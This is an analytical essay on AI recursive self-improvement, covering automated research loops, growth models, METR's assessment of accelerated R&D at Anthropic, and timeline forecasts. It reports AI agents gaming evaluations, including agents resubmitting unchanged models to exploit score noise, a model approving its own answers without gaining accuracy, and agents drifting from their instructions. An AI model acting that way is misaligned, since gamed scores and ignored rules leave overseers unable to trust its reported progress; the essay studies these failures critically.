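The same model probably did so well here and so badly on the two papers mainly because a score arrived after every half-hour experiment, so an agent could be wrong most of the time and still make progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post, describes an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 useful changes, which cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The scores automatically showed which experiments had failed. On an open question,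 someone has to notice that an experiment was too small to settle anything, or that the question needs restating. The reviews in the other study helped less because each rated a whole paper, and the agent still had to work out whether the data, the method or the question was at fault. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as the five agents that shared results, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the score.

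Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had a model train one slightly stronger than itself, which no one had tried in the earlier post-training experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet's data improved how Opus behaved but was not meant to make it more capable, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. This is still stage 2, because people set the goal and supplied the test.

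### A loop can be no better than its measure

In an improvement loop, a system proposes changes and keeps those that score well on some measure. If it happens to find an improvement that the measure misses, it can't distinguish that change from a useless one, so it can't build on it. It also keeps any change that scores well by mistake. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a model that approved more and more of its own answers while its accuracy stayed the same. In another study, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for.

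Even when the measure is fair, a loop can keep useless changes by chance. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and we test it on 100 of them. The standard deviation of its score is about 5 points. The loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever the score beats the previous best. If the errors are independent, Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formula predicts that the loop will keep about four of these changes and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, or about 12.5 points. On fresh tasks, the average gain would be zero. Some of Anthropic's agents tried to exploit this random variation in scores. In 26 of the 39 attempts that Chen, Wen and Kirchner classed as cheating, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score.

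Wu, Xu and colleagues list the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on recursive self-improvement. The checks they recommend include testing on tasks the loop has never used, repeating runs, and comparing the results with other ways of using the same resources. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and found that 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Only 22% ran the whole loop more than once and tested each result independently. An AI assistant did most of the classification. In a sample of 22 studies that a person also classified, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%, so the overall figures may be too high.

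Stage 5 also needs a test of the improver. Researchers can give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then see which produces the better result. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran this test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) was one of them, and its updated improver raised the score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. This result is direct evidence for one step of stage 5, but not for a chain of such steps.

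People also have to find something worth measuring. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. Without such a target, researchers and agents may overlook the same error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that developers could then become wrongly confident that a successor is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The agents at Anthropic could work on sycophancy only because people had already recognised it as a fault and built tests for it.

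### The cost of testing every change

Even a good measure may take too much compute to use often. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) had agents work through two series of programming and computer tasks, 194 in all, with each of two models. The models' weights stayed fixed, but three of the methods they tested rewrote an agent's instructions, skills or code between tasks and tested the new versions by repeating earlier tasks. Huxiu's figure for checking, 74.8% to 93.6%, is a share of only the tokens these methods used for improvement. When we include the tokens used on the tasks themselves, checking accounts for roughly 48% to 61%.

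A much simpler method did at least as well. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about its recent failures, without testing whether the new note was better than the old one. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the three elaborate methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Some of the accuracy differences were tiny. In one setting it scored 78.7% and its closest rival 77.5%, a difference of one task out of 89, but it used 215 million tokens and the rival used 763 million. Other loops may therefore avoid much of the token use that checking required in those three methods. The simple method still depended on checks, because the agent learned which tasks it had failed from tests supplied with the tasks.

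Changes to a frontier model take more time and computing power to test, because someone has to train the model first. The roughly 150 attempts on each of Anthropic's faults took about 75 hours of training on one chip. If each attempt took two weeks and a laboratory could run only one at a time, 150 attempts would take almost six years. Researchers therefore have to predict which few experiments are worth running. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training models to make these predictions, but they haven't tested this.

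### Working unattended on a fixed budget

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed resources poorly. Both Opus agents left most of their money unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. Some of the agents in RSI Arena also used a lot of computing power with little result. Letting such an agent plan a laboratory's largest training run would be a considerable risk.

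The Opus agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the instructions were lost when the software condensed the record of earlier work to fit the model's limited context. After their pilot runs, they had asked Claude Fable 5 to fix problems like these by rewriting the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, with little success.

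AIDE² nevertheless ran unattended for eight days, and the Athanor team for more than four. Both had a score to improve and a program that controlled the evaluation. Anthropic's agents began each attempt in a fresh session and read notes on what they had already tried, so they didn't have to keep days of conversation in context. Clear goals and frequent fresh starts may therefore compensate for much of the agents' unreliability, but someone has to set the goals and arrange the restarts.

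People still step in often during everyday development, as they did in over half of the successful half-day tasks at OpenAI. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, yet only 11.9% of pull requests involve very little human interaction. Some of that interaction may be habit or company policy, so the figure doesn't show how much human help the agents need.

### What would have to change

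The main disagreement is over how much open-ended judgement it takes to build a successor. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of research they tested. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, a system could reach stage 4 even if it judged research questions poorly, as long as people or other systems supplied good measures.

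The table lists each condition separately. A condition counts as disputed if informed people disagree about whether it is necessary or about how far models already meet it.

| Condition | Current state | What would show that it is met | Stages it blocks | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Opus 4.8 did the engineering for two projects, but experts rejected both papers | Experts accept agents' answers to many unpublished questions, with every failed attempt counted | 4 and 5 | Yes: Anthropic doubts that much of it is needed |
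| A trustworthy measure of improvement | People choose the goals and build most of the tests | Agents devise tests for a new quality, and gains on them hold up in independent tests | 3, 4 and 5 | Little dispute about the need |
| Affordable checking | Checking dominated the cost of improvement in three methods, but simple notes did as well for less | The full cost of each lasting gain falls from one round to the next | 5, and slows 3 and 4 | Yes: cheaper methods may avoid the problem |
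| Reliability over long runs | Agents work for days towards a score, but drift on open-ended projects | Agents finish projects lasting several weeks, within their instructions and without rescue | 4 and 5 | Yes: fresh sessions and better software may be enough |
| Good use of scarce computing power | Agents underspend, overspend or run uninformative experiments | On the same budget, an agent's experiments improve a large model as much as an expert team's | 4 and 5 | Yes: people disagree about how much it limits progress |
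| Lasting changes to a model's own weights | One model improved itself once, and another lost earlier lessons | Several edits in a row add ability without harming the rest | 3 | Yes: building a separate successor may make this unnecessary |
| Better improvers in each generation | One controlled test found a gain in a single step | New improvers beat old ones from the same start, over several generations | 5 | No: this is what stage 5 means |

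## Would self-training speed up progress abruptly?

Even if each new model is better than the last at building its successor, progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the one before. People who expect an abrupt speedup assume that the models' ability will grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

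I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the original argument in 1965:

1. People could build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

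Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's first premise is stronger than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research would be enough, even if it couldn't write a good novel, so modern versions start from automated research. The fourth step is the weak one, because Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly the gains from each redesign shrink. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better successor, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

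### When growth feeds on itself

Economists who study research use a formula that makes this missing premise explicit:

g = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the software's ability, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of ability cuts the growth rate by about 29% when effort stays the same.

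While people do the research, *R* can grow only as fast as laboratories hire. If AI does it, better software also means more research effort. In the simplest case *R* doubles whenever *A* doubles, and the formula becomes

g = *k* · *A*^(λ − β).

Growth now speeds up only if λ exceeds β, because each doubling of ability takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table is based on the assumptions that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

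| β | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 months | 0.75 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.6 months | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.85 | 7.1 months | 34 months | 12.3 years |

With β at 0.5, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula predicts infinite ability after about seven and a half years. Ability can't actually become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. But even in this explosive case, the second doubling is only about 12 days shorter than the first, and benchmarks are far too noisy to detect that. Progress can therefore be on the explosive side of the line for years before the acceleration is visible.

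Published estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate or slow down. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated the ratio λ/β at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both the ratio of 1.2 in the table's second row, where progress accelerates, and the ratio of 0.7 in its last row, where progress slows.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

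Research effort includes more than labour. Agents can propose a thousand experiments overnight, but somebody has to find the chips to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Suppose *R* in the growth formula has this form, and better software multiplies labour while the stock of chips stays the same. Doubling ability then raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which lowers the effective value of λ from 0.6 to 0.33. With β at 0.5, the second doubling takes about 6.8 months instead of 5.6, so the fixed stock of chips makes progress slow down rather than speed up.

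Laboratories are buying more chips. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, at least where small trials predict the results in a large model, and better researchers waste fewer experiments.

It is harder to tell whether labour can make up for missing compute at all. In Greenblatt's formula it always can to some extent, and a thousand times as much labour with the same chips gives about 45 times the progress. If research instead needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, the extra labour achieves nothing. No laboratory has had a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, so past data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth at that extreme.

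Anthropic's records of merged code offer a smaller test of the same idea, with coding and other work in place of labour and compute. Kwa (2026), giving an opinion that some colleagues at METR dispute, uses the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate the change in researchers' output. If half the job was not coding and was a strict bottleneck, researchers could never make use of more than twice as much code, yet they merged eight times as much. Assuming that each line is worth as much as before, Kwa finds that coding agents more than double a researcher's output in every standard model. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests instead that agents let people test more product ideas, while good ideas turn up about as often as before. Much of the extra code would then test ideas that come to nothing.

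### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little direct evidence about this until 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and what might stop it.

According to Thezvi, who quotes METR's assessment at length, the information the team could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR depends on donations and accepts no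 payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

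The estimate also changes with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the team included other laboratories' models. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less finely tuned to the tests. If Anthropic was only catching up, its past progress is a poor guide to how fast the whole field is moving. OpenAI's own index also suggested a much smaller speedup for its models.

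METR did not find models running the research by themselves. Staff said AI mainly assisted people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and says many of its conclusions match his. So progress roughly doubled before any model had reached stage 4.

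Readers can't check most of the assessment, which is a serious weakness. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster, and McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. METR could state its conclusions freely and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. But even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way, so the public has to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement.

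### Was it a doubling, and did AI cause it?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvement. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

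In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling caused by AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a figure above 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October, too late for most to affect the August report.

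METR's figure and Anthropic's September statement also measure different things. METR's 1.9 is the total acceleration from all causes, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The increase over the old rate is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. That is a large effect but less than a doubling, so METR's central estimates are compatible with Anthropic's statement. However, the 1.9 and the 80% are both uncertain enough that AI alone could have doubled the pace.

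Anthropic's own policy sets a slightly different test. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In an early November filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised that a separate analysis would follow within weeks, covering the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that by the end of the month, Anthropic had said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but had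 not said what it would do.

The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that the acceleration happened. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The timing also fits, since the speedup began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One Anthropic researcher said the team found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. But METR thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

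Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the scores show progress at only about 1.4 times the old rate, after allowing for the size of Claude Mythos Preview's training run. That run was much larger than those of earlier models, and a larger run tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that the jump might be temporary for the same reason. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the company's previous trend line, while the later Opus 4.7, which wasn't from the same new class of model, scored only about 1 point above it.

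With the public models alone, it is hard to tell a single jump from a steeper trend. As thezvi argues, the unreleased models make a steeper trend more likely, because they kept improving quickly after Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on information that readers are not allowed to see, and that the scores are the only part they can. That may be true, but it gives outsiders nothing more to examine.

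Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train the final models, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After accounting for growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough version of the calculation starts from METR's 80% and assumes that labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of their joint effect in Greenblatt's formula, which puts AI's share at 44% (55% of 80%).

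Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because its agents could use them, AI also caused some of the growth in compute. In practice, a loop that needs more chips for each round can go no faster than a company can obtain them. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting the compute available for research would be an effective way to slow the loop.

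The AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Infobae reports that METR names this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Salvaggio's objection applies here too, since scores on checkable tasks could rise twice as fast while research judgement improved at the old rate. But benchmarks can also understate progress. METR points out that models' scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though models have recently gone from competition problems to famous open ones.

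### How a twelvefold gain can mean twofold progress

Anthropic's staff describe a much bigger change than a doubling. The Indian Express reports that those who used the most capable internal model in October rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the number as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

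Even so, 12 and 1.9 need not contradict each other. As an illustration, take the 12 at face value and suppose it applies to half the work behind a new model. The other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, goes no faster. By Amdahl's law the whole process then runs

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast.

If the faster part were 52% of the work, the answer would be 1.9. These shares are invented to fit METR's estimate, so the agreement isn't evidence that either number is right.

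Cotra gets from twofold progress to a similar figure for labour by another route:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only the software side speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now grow 3 times as fast; if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
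2. Better software needs labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain in labour is perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold gain here means more than having ten times as many colleagues, because the extra colleagues would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Greenblatt defines it similarly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but after METR's assessment he said he had been seriously wrong.

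These two explanations fit the same numbers but predict different rates of future progress. If agents only ever speed up 52% of the work, even infinitely fast agents would raise the pace to only about 2.1 times the old rate, and Anthropic has nearly reached that limit already. Cotra's model has no such limit, though each further increase in pace takes a larger gain in labour. A sustained pace of 3 times the old rate would therefore be strong evidence against a bottleneck fixed at around half the work. It would still be consistent with Amdahl's law, because agents may take over more of the process. If they sped up 80% of it twelvefold, the whole process would run 3.75 times as fast.

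### Why the change might stay gradual

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses that law to criticise a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Naam reached a similarly sceptical view in September 2026 after searching public data for signs of explosive progress and finding none. He judged that models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rates had risen, which weakens his point, though those rates are for different tasks.

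Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September, judged the feedback loops in AI development "not currently strong enough" for runaway growth. This is consistent with a doubling of the pace, because in the growth model a single burst of extra research effort raises the growth rate once, and growth then slows again if β exceeds λ. Anthropic's pace would have to keep rising without ever larger chip purchases to show that the process sustains itself, and a year of data at about twice the old rate is too little to show that.

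In a paper published the same month, 22 researchers argue that a turning point may nevertheless be near. They rely partly on tentative extrapolations of how long a research project models can complete. These carry some weight, because a system that finishes month-long projects needs people far less often than one that finishes half-day tasks. But the two rejected conference papers suggest that projects with a clear goal may be much easier to automate than those without one, so the trend could level off when only projects without a clear goal remain.

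METR's assessment, which came out after both papers, gives the second some support. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Even if none of these limits stops progress within a year, that progress could be either steady or explosive.

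### Threshold or slope?

The growth formula has an exact threshold, where λ equals β, but progress barely changes when a laboratory passes it. If λ is 0.6, moving β from just above 0.6 to just below it changes the length of the second doubling by hours or days, and the difference becomes visible only after many more doublings.

The handover from people to AI is gradual too. Suppose human researchers supply 1 unit of effort and AI supplies 0.1, and AI's contribution doubles with each new model. Total effort rises from 1.1 to 1.2, then to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2. The first doubling adds 9% to the total, and the fifth adds 62%. Self-improvement doesn't begin with any single model, and the small gain between the first two could mislead someone into thinking it never will. METR made a related point in May 2026 when it criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance of substantial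 acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's factor of 2 is likewise a threshold set within a gradual increase so that the company knows when to act.

Even if agents took over research gradually, progress could speed up sharply as they took over the last few percent of the work. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the pace of the whole. If agents worked 100 times as fast as people, having them do half of the research would only double its pace. Having them do 95% would make it about 17 times as fast, 99% about 50 times, and all of it 100 times. This assumes that chips and training time would not become the new bottleneck.

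## How soon forecasters expect the trend to change

If progress speeds up most when agents take over the last few per cent of research, the timing of that speed-up depends on when agents can finish long projects without help. Many forecasters therefore start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

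### How METR measures a time horizon

METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks while a program scores the results. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. We can write such a curve as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

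where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a slope *b* of about 0.585. If *b* were 1, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes. Because the actual curve is flatter, the model still fails fairly often on short tasks, and its 90% horizon would be only about 7 minutes.

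Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with these systems. Unreliability matters less when a program can discard the failures than when someone has to read every result.

The method also needs tasks that the model fails, because only failures put an upper limit on the estimate. METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours, and few others come close. If the suite had five 20-hour tasks and they alone determined the curve's position, then with *b* at 0.585, a model that solved two of them would have a horizon of 10 hours, and one that solved three would have a horizon of 40. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. For this reason METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and it gave the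 horizon of the next model on its chart, Claude Mythos Preview, only as "at least 16 hours".

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin notes that none involves other agents, and that few require a model to manage scarce resources or penalize it for a mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside their companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that on METR's scale the same OpenAI models would manage tasks of about nine hours, 33 times as long.

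Part of that gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills. An expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast, so the same task counts as shorter inside an AI company. The remaining factor of at least three probably reflects how messy real research is.

### Three doubling times and a month of work

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives very different doubling times for the 50% horizon depending on which models it includes. The horizon doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, every 131 days among those released since 2023, and every 196 days among those released since 2019. METR's original estimate, also based on models since 2019, was about 7 months. In March, METR corrected its method, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but a reduction of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

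Later estimates of the doubling time are close to 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic wrote in June that horizons were doubling "roughly every four months". The shortest estimate may be partly due to noise. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more steadily than the 50% horizon, and said that some METR staff suspected the latest 50% values were too high.

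We can extend each trend to a task that takes a person a month, or 160 working hours. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Reaching 160 hours would take a fortyfold increase, or log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 160 hours in December 2027, about 21 months after METR tested the model in March 2026. The table shows the results for other starting points and doubling times.

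| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks, March 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, March 2026 | July 2027 | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's real tasks, October 2026 | January 2029 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

The starting point matters at least as much as the doubling time. The dates in the top row may be too late, because 16 hours was only a lower bound. Those in the bottom row may be too early, because they use the benchmark's doubling times, and Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October.

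The doubling time might also shrink. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should soon manage several months. One of his readers replied that junior programmers who handle multiweek tasks well still can't run a project that lasts years. If the reader is right, long projects need abilities that shorter ones don't test.

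### The public index

Naam's November version of METR's chart still ends with Mythos Preview, so forecasters have increasingly turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no such ceiling. By Epoch AI's figures, the best public score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching roughly 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then.

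The index has risen fairly steadily since then. It gained about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, close to Epoch AI's trend of 15. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or every 4 months. This fits the 4-month estimates but doesn't independently confirm them, since the rule comes from the models on METR's chart.

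Two later measurements from inside the companies disagree about whether a new acceleration has begun. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen at nearly twice their old rate, while OpenAI's own index showed only a small increase, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, whereas advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's public index. If so, Anthropic's index better measures the skills that a self-improvement loop needs, while Epoch AI's better measures general ability. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

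### What each forecaster is predicting

People use "timeline" to mean the time until any of several events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes the arrival of three kinds of AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as existing once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher can also take over the rest of AI research. A top-expert-dominating AI can automate all white-collar work. The group's newest forecasts appear in thezvi's post *Quickly, There's No Time*.

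Other forecasters define their own events. Jack Clark of Anthropic forecast when an AI would build its successor with no human involvement, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and, separately, "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from its users. Toby Ord gave his view on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of his essays on AI and compute.

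| Who | Event | Date or probability | Stated | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 | April 2026 | |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters, quoted by thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same forecasters | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | As above |
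| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, a target | September 2026 | People supervise it |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months | November 2026 | |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | November 2026 | Follows from automated AI research |
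| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Surveyed April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Toby Ord | Slower growth in AI's abilities | "Appreciable slowing in 2027+" | 2026 | |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts are about different events. Metaculus's two questions drew about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, yet their dates are four years apart. OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast both fall in 2028, but OpenAI's automated researcher would still have a human supervisor, while Clark's system would need no people. A company's target also reflects what it is trying to do, which may differ from what it expects to happen.

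Differences in the event being forecast can't explain the largest gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050. AGI as the institute defines it is a similar achievement to automating all white-collar work, which sounds at least as hard. Forecasters can differ from each other by more than twenty years, while changing the event moves a single forecaster's date by a few. The institute's experts answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and might give earlier dates now.

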